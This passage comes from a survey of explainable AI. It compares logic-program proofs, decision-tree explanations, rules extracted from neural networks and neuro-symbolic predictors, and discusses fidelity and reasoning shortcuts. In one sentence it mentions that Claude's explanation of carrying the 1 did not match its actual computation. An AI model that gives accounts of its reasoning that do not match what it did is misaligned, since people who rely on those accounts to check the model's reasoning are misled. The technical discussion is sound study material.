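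Tudor and colleagues describe one such application, s(LAW), which uses s(CASP) to reason about decisions by courts and public authorities. It can represent legal rules that are ambiguous or leave room for discretion, and it justifies its conclusions in ordinary language. But because those conclusions get their authority from the law, someone still has to check that the program represents the law correctly.

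The law's authority doesn't settle what its words refer to. Suppose a tax exemption applies to a person's "dwelling" and the taxpayer lives on a boat. If someone enters the boat as a dwelling, a program can prove that the exemption applies. But if the tax office disputes that the boat is a dwelling, the proof can't settle the case, and a court has to decide.

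## How far a logic program's proof explains its answer to a reader

A logic program's proof could be a poor explanation even if users agree on what the program's names refer to and accept its rules. The proof may not match what the computer did, may include conditions that made no difference to the answer, or may be too long to follow. Systems with no neural part are the most favourable case for logic-based explanation because everything that determines their answers is written down.

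### Proofs recorded during the search and proofs built afterwards

A backward-chaining system builds its proof while it searches for the answer. Arias and colleagues define a proof tree in s(CASP) as the list of statements on the path of the successful proof, together with those showing that the global constraints hold. The tree faithfully reports the steps the computer took to reach the answer, but it leaves out failed attempts. For example, the tree for the proof that Pengu doesn't fly omits s(CASP)'s first attempt, which was to show that he isn't a bird. Someone who wants to know why the answer holds doesn't need the failed attempts, but a programmer who wants to know why the program is slow does.

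Most users see only part of the search. s(CASP) can print a justification tree at three levels of detail, and the shortest shows only statements the programmer has selected. The longest includes auxiliary predicates created by the compiler, which Arias and colleagues say a reader needs to understand every detail. Even with s(CASP), someone has to choose between a complete record and a readable one.

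Most answer set programming systems don't work backwards from a query. They get to an answer, and then to a justification, roughly as follows.

1. The system instantiates the program.
2. It treats the resulting rules as constraints on which statements can be true together, and passes them to a satisfiability solver. The solver looks for a combination of true and false that meets every constraint. It tries a value, works out what follows, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction.
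3. It returns an answer set, which lists the statements that came out true.
4. If the user wants reasons, another program looks for rules that support a particular statement in the list.

For the bird program with the fact `bird(pengu)`, the answer set is `{bird(tweety), bird(pengu), penguin(pengu), ab(pengu), flies(tweety)}`. It includes `flies(tweety)` but contains no reason for it. The justification program can find the rule for `flies`, check that Tweety is a bird and that `ab(tweety)` is missing from the set, and print the same tree as a backward-chaining system would. The tree is a valid proof, but it doesn't describe how the solver got its answer. The solver could have settled the statements in a different order, or guessed some and checked them later.

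A proof built afterwards is therefore unfaithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, to the steps the solver took, as Claude's explanation about carrying the 1 was to its own steps. But the proof is better evidence of how the system will behave, because a correct solver can return only answers that the rules support. Someone who understands the rules can work out how the answer would change if a fact changed. A neural network has no such guarantee of agreeing with the method of addition taught in school.

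In 1992 Wick and Thompson separated an expert system's explanation from its reasoning. People often do the same. A mechanic may check four parts before finding that the fuel pump is broken, but the customer only wants to hear about the pump. The mechanic's explanation is a reconstruction, and a good one if the pump was the cause. The disadvantage is that somebody has to check that the explanation and the reasoning agree, whereas a backward-chaining proof comes from the search itself.

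Building justifications afterwards can also take much longer. Arias and colleagues compared s(CASP) with xclingo, a tool that adds justifications to a solver-based system, by asking the program that recommends heart failure treatments about a single drug. The program had 1,024 answer sets, because treatments unrelated to the question could be either in or out. xclingo took 1 minute 53 seconds to justify the selected and discarded treatments in all of them. s(CASP) took 0.35 seconds, because it built only a partial answer set. The developers of s(CASP) ran this comparison on one query, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

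The explanations also differed in content. To justify recommending ACE inhibitors, xclingo printed six lines and s(CASP) printed 25. The six lines include the stage of the patient's disease and the measurement of the heart's pumping, but not the program's failure to find evidence of pregnancy or a history of angioedema. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but a doctor couldn't tell from it that the recommendation assumed the absence of both, which could harm the patient if it were wrong. Other methods of building proofs afterwards avoid this gap. One of them, LABAS, explains why a statement is absent by showing what blocks each way of deriving it, although Arias and colleagues think it may give too much detail.

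### Conditions that made no difference

A proof can report the computer's steps correctly and still give a false impression of what the answer depends on. The simplest example is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. Every path through the tree amounts to an if-then rule. Many researchers consider decision trees the standard example of a model that people can understand.

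Consider an alarm that goes off if a detector senses smoke or if another senses heat. A decision tree for it could look like this:

```
Smoke?
    yes: alarm
    no:  Heat?
             yes: alarm
             no:  no alarm
```

If there is heat but no smoke, the alarm goes off, and the path gives the explanation "because there was no smoke and there was heat". The computer did check for smoke first, but the absence of smoke is no reason for an alarm, and the heat would have set it off either way. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) use a tree of exactly this form as their first example in *On Explaining Decision Trees*. They found the same tree in a book, where it sorts points on a graph into crosses and circles.

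They define precisely what a better explanation would contain. Let μ(x) be the tree's answer for an input x, and let E be a set of conditions that hold in the case at hand, where the answer was c. E is an explanation without redundancy if

- every input x that satisfies E has μ(x) = c, and
- for every smaller set E′ made by removing conditions from E, some input satisfies E′ but gets a different answer.

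In the alarm example, E = {heat} meets both requirements. The set {no smoke, heat} fails the second, because heat still guarantees an alarm when "no smoke" is removed.

A computer can find such a set by trying to remove each condition in turn. The only path to "no alarm" requires no smoke and no heat. If we drop the condition about smoke, the presence of heat still rules out that path, so the smoke condition is unnecessary. If we drop the condition about heat, nothing rules out "no alarm", so we must keep it.

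The proof that Pengu doesn't fly has the same fault. It cites the fact that he is a bird, although being a penguin is enough. Arias and colleagues call their trees minimal, and they are in the sense that each tree leaves out everything irrelevant to the query, such as facts about Tweety, but they aren't always minimal in the stricter sense of Izza and colleagues.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), by the same three researchers, proves that better tree-learning algorithms can't remove the problem. Suppose the answer is yes if at least one of m conditions holds. The tree can stop once it finds a condition that holds, but until then it has to keep testing. Whatever the order, some path therefore tests all m conditions and finds that only the last one holds. That path contains m conditions, but the last is enough to explain the answer. With 50 detectors instead of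 two, the tree could explain an alarm by listing 49 detectors that didn't go off and one that did.

They then measured how often this happens in practice. They trained decision trees on public datasets, 67 in all, with two tools. One was ITI, and the other came from Interpretable AI, a company that sells decision trees as models people can understand. The results were:

| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
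|---|---|---|
| Paths with an unnecessary condition, on average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible inputs that those paths cover, on average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Possible inputs covered in the worst tree | 89% | 98% |

Each of the 24 example trees from textbooks and other publications also had at least one path with unnecessary conditions. In one medical tree, 65% of the paths had them, which could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. The problem was worst in deep trees. One path in a tree trained on thyroid data had a length of 40, although five or six features were enough to guarantee the answer.

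The figures for possible inputs count every combination of values equally, including some that may never occur, so they don't measure how many real patients or defendants would get an explanation with unnecessary conditions. These conditions are also easy to remove, which took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the trees from Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for those from ITI. Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees also need explaining, and that a computer can do this quickly and rigorously because the trees are explicit.

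However, the shortened explanation is no longer a record of the steps, because it leaves out the smoke check that the computer did perform. A reader looking for a fault in the smoke detector needs the full path, though the shortened version is better for finding out what set off the alarm. A path may also have several shortened versions. Izza and colleagues found 39 for one path of length 10.

A proof can also leave out other reasons that would be enough for the same answer. Suppose Pengu also has a broken wing and the program has a rule that injured birds are abnormal. The search stops at the first exception it can prove. If it proves the injury first, the proof gives only that reason for Pengu not flying, and a reader might expect him to fly once the wing heals. Arias and colleagues describe a similar case in a program that recommends treatments for poor eyesight. The program has two ways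 to justify rejecting laser surgery for a patient called Peter, but s(CASP) prints only the one about his lack of money. Finding every justification takes more searching, so Arias and colleagues suggest making it an option.

### When the rules are too long to follow

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton describes a strict form of transparency called simulatability, for which a person must be able to consider the whole model at once and work through its calculations in a reasonable time. Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable merely because of its form, since a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a small neural network. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) similarly counts a single-unit network as simulatable but excludes systems with too many rules.

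Lipton also distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work needed for one answer. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has more than a million endpoints (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), but anyone can follow one path. The largest tree that Izza and colleagues list had 9,969 nodes, but no path went deeper than 60 levels. A proof benefits from this difference because it concerns a single answer. A reader can use the proof to check that answer without learning much about what the system would do in other cases.

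Researchers still use Lipton's criterion. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares several types of interpretable model and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can trace them.

Marcus gives an example from industry in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, an April 2026 article about Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. He says leaked source code shows that Claude Code has at its centre a 3,167-line file, much of which is an if-then conditional with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. He argues that this makes Claude Code a neuro-symbolic system and vindicates his long-standing view of where AI needed to go, though he also calls the symbolic code "a mess".

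The figures are Marcus's own, and ordinary software is full of conditionals, so they are weak evidence for his broader claim about AI. They do illustrate that explicit rules can be hard to read. An instruction at the twelfth level runs only if the program gets through every level around it, so a reader has to keep track of all those conditions. Just 20 independent yes-or-no choices among the 486 branch points would allow more than a million combinations. A developer could record which branches the program took in one run, and that record would be much shorter than the code. But predicting what the program will do in another run could mean reading much of the file.

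The number of lines is only a rough guide to how hard a set of rules is to follow. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues distinguish other features that could matter, including how often the same conditions recur and how many new concepts the rules define. In an example from an earlier paper on the same question, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), one line defines "windy" as an alien checking the news or coughing. Later lines can use that word instead of repeating both conditions.

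New concepts make the later rules shorter, but the reader has to learn each concept first. In the 2019 experiments, the researchers therefore named only some recurring combinations of conditions. Similarly, the predicate `ab` in the bird program keeps the rule for flying short however many exceptions there are, but the reader has to look up another rule to find out what counts as abnormal.

### Experiments with learned rules

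The AI researcher Donald Michie called a rule-learning program ultra-strong if people who receive its rules become measurably better at the task themselves. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) applied this test to Metagol, a system that learns logic programs from examples. Participants couldn't learn one relation from the examples alone, but they could correctly apply Metagol's definition of it. This is good evidence that people can use a learned rule, at least in some cases, and can learn something from it that they wouldn't have worked out themselves.

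Another experiment in the paper tested how well people understood logic programs with and without invented predicates, which are auxiliary predicates that a learning system defines for itself, such as FOLD's `ab0`. Comprehension depended on the program's complexity and on whether it contained predicates without meaningful names. Replacing the names, as McDermott suggested, does not change the proof, but this result suggests that it affects what people can do with the program.

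Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, looked for harm as well as benefit. They measured the effect of an explanation as

effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it,

so a negative value means that people did worse because of it. They first tried noughts and crosses with university students, German middle-school pupils and people recruited online, and found no consistent effect. They suggest that the adults already knew the game too well to improve, and that the explanations overwhelmed the younger pupils.

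They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match those of noughts and crosses, but few people would recognise them.

A learning system called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules refer to pairs. A player has a pair when they hold two territories of a winning combination and the third is still free. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one. The rule for winning in three moves is more complicated. The player first makes exactly one pair, the opponent's reply removes it, and the player must then be able to win in two moves from the resulting position.

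Every participant answered 15 test questions, practised on nine more with the correct answers shown, and then took a second test with rotated and mirrored versions of the first 15 positions. During practice, one group also saw explanations of why a move was right or wrong. To make these, the researchers translated MIPlain's rules into English, with some manual adjustments, and added pictures of the board. The main analysis covered 58 of the 90 online participants, 29 in each group, to exclude people who were already very good or had trouble with the interface.

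The explanations made no difference to how well people found wins in one move. The group with explanations did better at finding wins in two moves (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, the groups started level, but the explanations made people worse (p = 0.005). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. With three comparisons, a cautious researcher would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.017. Only the harm at three moves meets that threshold, so it is better supported than the benefit at two moves. A similar test with students had only two people in one group and seven in the other, too few to support a conclusion.

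Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. If a rule is too complex to learn, people pick up only part of it and do worse. If using the rule takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly, it doesn't help. They estimate complexity by counting how many programs a learner would have to choose between. With the building blocks in this game, their formula gives 32ⁿ programs with n rules:

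| Rules | Possible programs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | about 1 million |
| 7 | about 34 billion |

The researchers concluded from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that the online group could handle about two rules and the students about four. The strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules when written out in full.

This explanation is plausible, but Ai and colleagues estimated the limits from the same experiment they used to test it. Predicting which rules would do harm, and then running a new experiment to check, would give much stronger evidence. A later paper, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), still presents the cognitive window as a conjecture.

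The written descriptions also suggest that people may be unable to repeat an explanation they have seen. Online participants who had seen the explanations wrote 37 descriptions of how they tried to win in two moves, and only two met the researchers' standard for a good description. Among students who had seen them, nine of 23 did. Nobody in any group wrote a good description of how to win in three moves.

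These experiments tested whether people could learn a strategy and use it in new positions. A doctor who reads the s(CASP) proof about ACE inhibitors instead has to compare its 25 lines with what they know about one patient. That may be easier, because the doctor doesn't have to remember the rules afterwards. Arias and colleagues measured how long s(CASP) took to produce this proof, but they didn't test whether doctors could find a mistake in it.

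## Rules extracted from trained neural networks

A logic program's proof comes from the same rules that produced the answer. A neural network has no written rules, but once it is trained, researchers can look for rules that imitate it. Such a surrogate is meant to combine the network's accuracy with an explanation people can read. How faithful the explanation is depends on how closely the rules match the network's outputs and whether they reach those outputs in the same way.

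### How TREPAN questions a network

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, an early method that builds a decision tree from a network's answers. TREPAN doesn't use the network's weights, so it works on any classifier that accepts inputs and returns answers.

1. TREPAN runs the training examples through the network and labels each one with the network's answer, even if that answer is wrong.
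2. It looks for the question that best separates examples with different labels. This can be a simple question, such as whether income is above a certain amount, or one that asks whether at least two of three conditions hold.
3. If too few examples reach some point in the tree, TREPAN makes up more and asks the network to classify them. It picks a random value for each feature, following how often the values occur in the training data, but keeps to the answers that lead to that point.
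4. It ends a branch when it is confident that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same answer.
5. It continues with the most promising branch until the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

The paths through the finished tree are the extracted rules. To choose which branch to expand next, TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach each branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that receives 40% of inputs and disagrees with the network on 10% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% of inputs and disagrees on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

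Fidelity measures the result:

fidelity = number of inputs on which the rules and the network agree ÷ number of inputs tested.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on small networks with at most 40 hidden units. They also trained ordinary decision trees directly on the data, with a standard algorithm called C4.5. On examples that neither the networks nor the trees had trained on, the results were:

| Task | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree |
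|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, and smaller. For protein-coding DNA, they had 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5. This makes them good classifiers, but not necessarily good descriptions of the networks.

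In the promoter task, the tree and the network each classify whether a stretch of DNA is a promoter, a place where a cell starts to read a gene. They disagreed on 14.3% of the examples. Because the question is yes-or-no, one of them is right whenever they disagree. The network's accuracy was only three percentage points higher, so the network was right and the tree wrong on about 8.7% of all examples, and the reverse on about 5.7%. When the tree corrects the network's mistakes, its accuracy goes up, but it explains an answer the network didn't give.

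### What 95% fidelity leaves open

Suppose a bank tests a set of extracted rules on 1,000 loan applications, and the rules agree with the network on 950, so their fidelity is 95%. All 50 disagreements could involve the 60 self-employed applicants. Fidelity would then be about 17% for the self-employed (10 ÷ 60) and 100% for everyone else. A self-employed applicant who asked for an explanation would usually get the reasons for a decision the network hadn't made.

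The bank can easily find this problem by calculating fidelity separately for each group, if it thinks of the right groups. Correlated features cause another problem that this calculation won't reveal. Suppose the network refuses everyone who lives in a certain district, while the rules refuse everyone who earns less than £20,000. If everyone in the test data who lives in that district earns less than £20,000, and nobody else does, the fidelity is 100%. A regulator who read the rules would conclude that the bank decides by income, and would not find out about the district until someone who lived there and earned more applied for a loan.

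TREPAN's made-up examples could help here because it picks a value for each feature separately. Some examples would be well-paid applicants from the district, and the network's outputs for them would show that income isn't what matters. But this method also produces applicants who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Some of the tree's few tests may then describe how the network classifies these impossible applicants.

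Even if the extracted rules agreed with the network on every possible input, they would only help a bank predict the network's decisions. As with the school method of addition, matching outputs wouldn't tell an engineer how the network computes its decisions.

### Surrogates and what the network learned

People also study surrogates to find out what a network has learned about the world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested whether a surrogate with high fidelity always contains what the network learned. The networks predicted a number, such as a person's medical insurance costs, and the surrogates were linear formulas, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The same question applies to surrogates made of rules.

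For numbers, exact agreement is too much to ask, so Eshbaugh measured fidelity as

R² = 1 − (average squared difference between surrogate and network) ÷ (variance of the network's outputs).

An R² of 1 means that the surrogate matches the network perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the network's average output. Computing R² against the real costs instead of the network's outputs measures a model's accuracy. On the insurance data, the surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. But its R² on the real costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear formula fitted directly to the data. Someone who wanted to understand insurance costs would have done better to use the linear formula than the network and its surrogate.

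The surrogate missed the remaining 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, which contained the network's advantage over the plain formula. Why the surrogate did worse than the plain formula is harder to explain. If the network's errors had been unrelated to the features, the best linear fit to the network's outputs would also have been the best linear fit to the costs. The size of the gap may therefore depend on this particular network or on how the data were divided.

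A surrogate can be inaccurate and still faithful, since a faithful description of a network has to reproduce its mistakes. In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained networks on California house prices, leaving out the homes with the highest and lowest 10% of incomes. Although fidelity was about 0.65 for both middle incomes and the highest, the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network for middle incomes and more accurately for the highest.

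Rules can also be more accurate than the network they are meant to explain. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, used an evolutionary algorithm to find rules. It starts with a varied collection of rule sets, favours those that agree most often with the network, and combines and alters them over 200 generations. In one set of experiments on medical data, they trained the networks on the 80% of cases with the least extreme values. They then measured how often the networks and the rules gave the correct diagnosis, both for new cases of this kind and for the extreme cases they had left out:

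| Dataset | Network, typical cases | Rules, typical cases | Network, extreme cases | Rules, extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 90.9% |
| Heart disease | 88.8% | 90.0% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| Diabetes | 74.9% | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% |

These accuracy figures also put limits on fidelity. For typical breast cancer cases, the network was always right, so the rules' fidelity equaled their accuracy, 94.7%. For extreme cases, the rules were right 15 percentage points more often than the network, so they must have disagreed with it on at least 15% of those cases, and their fidelity was at most 85%.

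Kodavanti and colleagues take the results on extreme cases as a sign that the rules capture general principles where the network fits noise. But when they trained the breast cancer network on 95% of the data instead of 80%, the network was right on 98.7% of the extreme cases and the rules on 93.3%. And where the rules do give better diagnoses than the network, they are worse at predicting what it will do. A hospital that used the network and showed doctors the rules would give them the wrong explanation for many unusual patients.

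It could use the rules to make the diagnosis instead, as Rudin recommends. When the algorithm also rewarded shorter rules, the average number of conditions for breast cancer fell from 38.6 to 1.5, with no loss of accuracy on typical cases. But then the network may not be needed. The same algorithm, trained directly on the patients' real diagnoses, found rules with an average of three conditions. These were right on 95.3% of typical cases and 92.2% of extreme ones, compared with 94.7% and 92.5% for the short rules extracted from the network.

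In another experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues pretended that the original data were lost and evolved rules to match the network on random inputs. The accuracy of the breast cancer rules fell to 92.7% on typical cases and 86.7% on extreme ones. The researchers attribute the drop to the rules copying the network's bad behaviour where it had little training data. If so, the rules lost accuracy partly because they described the network better.

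### Rules that hold for every input

All of these fidelity figures come from a limited set of inputs. *NN2Rules* (2022) instead breaks the whole network down into a list of rules meant to match it on every input, which gives a fidelity of 100% by design. The complete list is harder to read than a selection from it, but a selection no longer matches the network in every case.

Checking rules that come from another method can be very slow. If a network's units turn negative sums into zero, a unit is active when it passes on its sum. Once we know which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a computer can quickly check a rule against it. But a network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. The small networks in the NeuroRule experiments had 48 units, which allows about 281 trillion combinations.

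*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking whether a rule is true is "co-NP-complete" for networks of this type. A single input that breaks a rule shows that it is false, but nobody knows a method that can quickly confirm every true rule, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof turns any logical puzzle of a certain standard type into a network whose output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. The rule "the output always stays below 1" is then true exactly when the puzzle can't be solved, so a fast way to check rules would also solve all such puzzles quickly. It is at least as hard to check whether a set of rules is free of contradictions, or whether it determines an answer for every input.

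These results concern the worst case. Verification programs can often rule out many combinations at once, and that may be enough for a particular rule. Wurm knew of no earlier attempts to verify extracted rules, but researchers had introduced a method in 2019. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) describe the current version in *Prophecy*.

Prophecy's rules are about neurons inside the network rather than the input. The tool runs the network on many examples and records the activity of the neurons in one layer. It then trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from that activity. Each path through the tree gives a rule, for example that if neuron 4 is on and neuron 7 is off, the network will output "2". A verification program called Marabou then searches for an input that meets the rule's conditions but produces a different output. If Marabou shows that no such input exists,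 the rule is proven.

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule applies to the ten neurons in the last layer, which presumably hold one score for each digit. It requires the neuron for 5 to be above about 2,203 and those for all other digits except 9 to be below 1,779. If these are the scores, the rule already puts 5 ahead of every other digit except 9, so Marabou only had to rule out 9. The proof is sound, but the rule is close to a statement that the network answers "5" when the score for 5 is the highest.

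A rule for the digit 2 was more informative because it concerned an earlier layer with 32 neurons, but it was harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou showed that the network could not rank any digit from 4 to 9 above 2 when the rule's 15 conditions held, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. Both checks covered only images whose pixels and neuron values stayed within the ranges found in the training images that satisfied the rule.

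Verification can also explain a single decision in terms of the original input. A formal abductive explanation is a set of feature values that forces the network's output and has no redundant members, which is the standard Izza and colleagues set for decision trees. To find one, a procedure can try removing the input's values one at a time, much as Gopinath and colleagues describe for the conditions in Prophecy's rules. If an applicant got a loan, for example, the procedure might let her age vary while keeping everything else fixed. Age drops out of the explanation if the verifier proves that the network would approve the loan at any age, while income stays if varying it could lead to a refusal.

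Such an explanation avoids both problems in the loan example. It holds for self-employed applicants too, and it can't give income as a sufficient reason if the network decides by district, because the verifier would find an applicant with the same income whom the network refuses. However, it doesn't describe the network's steps, and it may not be the smallest possible set of features, since removing features in a different order can give a different result.

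This method is slow because every removal needs its own proof. Each handwritten digit image in this dataset has 784 pixels, so at 15 seconds per pixel, a single explanation would take more than three hours. The result would be a list of pixels that few people could understand.

Rules for large models are even harder to prove. Gopinath and colleagues also applied Prophecy to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to find rules for when it confuses cars and trucks. The layer they examined has 263,168 values, compared with 32 in the digit network. They extracted rules in 81 seconds but tested them only on examples and didn't try to prove them. One rule for identifying misclassified images gave no false alarms on the training data, but only 36% of the new images it flagged were misclassified. The lack of false alarms in training didn't guarantee that the rule would hold on new images,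 as a proof would have.

### Naming the parts of a network

The loan rules were about income and addresses, which people had named before training. In image recognition the input is pixels, so readable rules need larger units such as objects. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) takes these units from inside a convolutional network, in which small filters scan the image and each responds to a particular pattern. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), convolutional networks suit rule extraction better than transformers do, because single filters tend to detect local visual concepts.

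NeSyFOLD measures how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds to every training image. It sets a threshold for each filter and records a 1 if the response is above it and a 0 if not. A later version of FOLD then learns rules from this table of ones and zeros. One rule might be:

```
target(X,'2') :- not 3(X), 54(X), not ab1(X).
```

An image belongs to class 2 if filter 3 is off, filter 54 is on and no exception applies. This is what the system has actually learned, and at this stage the rule has no words in it. A separate program adds them afterwards:

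```
target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).
```

To name a filter, the program finds the images to which it responds most strongly and marks the area that causes the response. People have already labelled every pixel in these images with the object it belongs to. For each object, the program calculates

score = labelled pixels of the object inside the marked area ÷ all pixels in the marked area,

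adds up the scores over the images, and rescales the totals. The filter gets the name of the object with the highest total, together with any others that come close. If a filter scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, its name could be `cabinets1 door1`. A proof that uses this predicate doesn't tell the reader whether the picture contains a cabinet, a door or both.

NeSyFOLD can only name filters with words that people have used in the image labels. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) found that the labels for another set of images left out some of the things their own model relied on, such as a ship's mast and the blaze on a dog's face, which was too fine a detail for the labels. NeSyFOLD would have to name a filter that responds to one of these after something else. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also point out that a single filter need not correspond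 to any one human concept.

A wrong name can mislead readers more than a number. Suppose filter 54 responds to white tiles, but the program calls it `bathtub` because the tiled areas in its images mostly contain bathtubs. The rule would work as before, as expected from the renaming test. But when the system mistook a tiled kitchen for a bathroom, its proof would include the claim that the picture contained a bathtub. A reader who saw `54(X)` would know they still had to find out what it meant.

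Converting each filter's response to a one or a zero also reduces accuracy. If the threshold is 10, a response of 9.9 becomes 0, while responses of 10.1 and 40 both become 1. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta found that accuracy and fidelity generally fell as they added more types of scene, which they attribute to this loss of information. For the hardest set, with ten types of room, they learned the rules from only the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident. NeSyFOLD still did better than the earlier system presented in *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020), which also lost information when it turned filters into logic.

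A follow-up, *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), adapts the network to rule extraction by training its filters to give responses close to 0 or 1. Compared with the best earlier version of NeSyFOLD, accuracy rose by 9% on average and the rule sets became 53% smaller. The new system came within 3% of the original network's accuracy. If these accuracy figures are percentage points, the earlier version was about 12 points less accurate than the network.

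In both systems, the rules can replace the last layers of the network and produce the classification. s(CASP) can then print a proof for each classification, which is faithful to the new system from the filters onwards. The proof doesn't explain how the filters' ones and zeros were computed, or how the original network works, which may give a different answer. The same applies to the system in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, which reports that using rules as the decision layer gave 5.14% higher accuracy than a standard vision transformer.

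Smaller rule sets are easier to read, but the training method in the follow-up may also leave less for them to explain. It assigns a few filters to each class and trains their outputs towards 1 on every image of that class and towards 0 on images of other classes. One variant assigns the filters at random. If a filter belonged only to the class "bathroom" and met this target perfectly, it would identify every bathroom image by itself. The rule would then need only one condition, and it would explain only that the picture shows a bathroom because the bathroom filter is on.

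## Neural perception combined with logical rules

NeSyFOLD begins with a trained network and adds the rules and names afterwards. Other neuro-symbolic systems work in the opposite order. People write a rule with named predicates, and a neural network then learns to supply the facts from raw input such as images. A driving system might use these rules:

```
stop :- pedestrian.
stop :- red_light.
```

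In the bird program, a person entered the fact that Pengu is a penguin. Here, a network has to determine from a dashcam picture whether `pedestrian` and `red_light` are true. Every answer still comes with a proof that cites a rule people have approved, but whether the proof is a good explanation depends on what `pedestrian` represents inside the network.

### How the two parts produce an answer

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system a neuro-symbolic predictor. Its first part, the concept extractor, is a neural network that gives each concept a probability. The second part applies a fixed rule to the concepts to derive the answer.

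DeepProbLog, a programming language based on the logic language Prolog, does this by adding up probabilities. In simplified form, the probability of an answer y for an image x is

p(y | x) = (1/Z) × Σ [c and y satisfy the rule] × p(c | x),

where the sum runs over every assignment c of true or false to the concepts. The bracket is 1 if the assignment and the answer are consistent with the rule, and 0 otherwise. The number Z makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1.

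Suppose the extractor gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, and treats the two as independent. The sum then has four terms:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Probability | Answer under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | go |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | stop |
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | stop |

The probability of "stop" is 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.92. The table doubles in length with every new concept, so DeepProbLog first compiles the rule into a more compact form.

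People usually label each training picture only with the correct action, because labelling every object is expensive. Training then makes the correct actions more probable without checking the concepts. If the extractor in the example had given the pedestrian 0.9 and the red light 0.2, the probability of "stop" would still be 0.92, so training on actions alone does not favour the correct concept probabilities over these wrong ones.

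The Semantic Loss method uses the rule only during training, when it penalises a network whose concepts and answers break the rule. A proof assembled from the network's concepts would therefore be a reconstruction, like those that justification programs build for answer set solvers. DeepProbLog applies the rule each time it answers, which makes it a better case for logic-based explanation. But a proof based on the most likely assignment, a red light and no pedestrian, would cover only 0.72 of the answer's 0.92 probability.

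### Right answers from wrong concepts

Marconato and colleagues say a reasoning shortcut occurs when a system gives accurate answers that comply with the rule but grounds its concepts incorrectly. In their simplest example, a system learns to recognise handwritten digits from their sums. The training data contain just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the rule of addition is fixed and correct.

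Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0, and six pairs add up to 5. If the network processes each image separately and always reads the same digit in the same way, 10 × 6 = 60 readings of the four digits fit the data perfectly, and only one of them is the intended one. For example, the network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and calculate 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

The right extra data would solve this problem. If we add 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, the 5 can only be read as 5, which then determines the 4, the 3 and the 2. But some tasks have shortcuts even if the training data contain every possible case.

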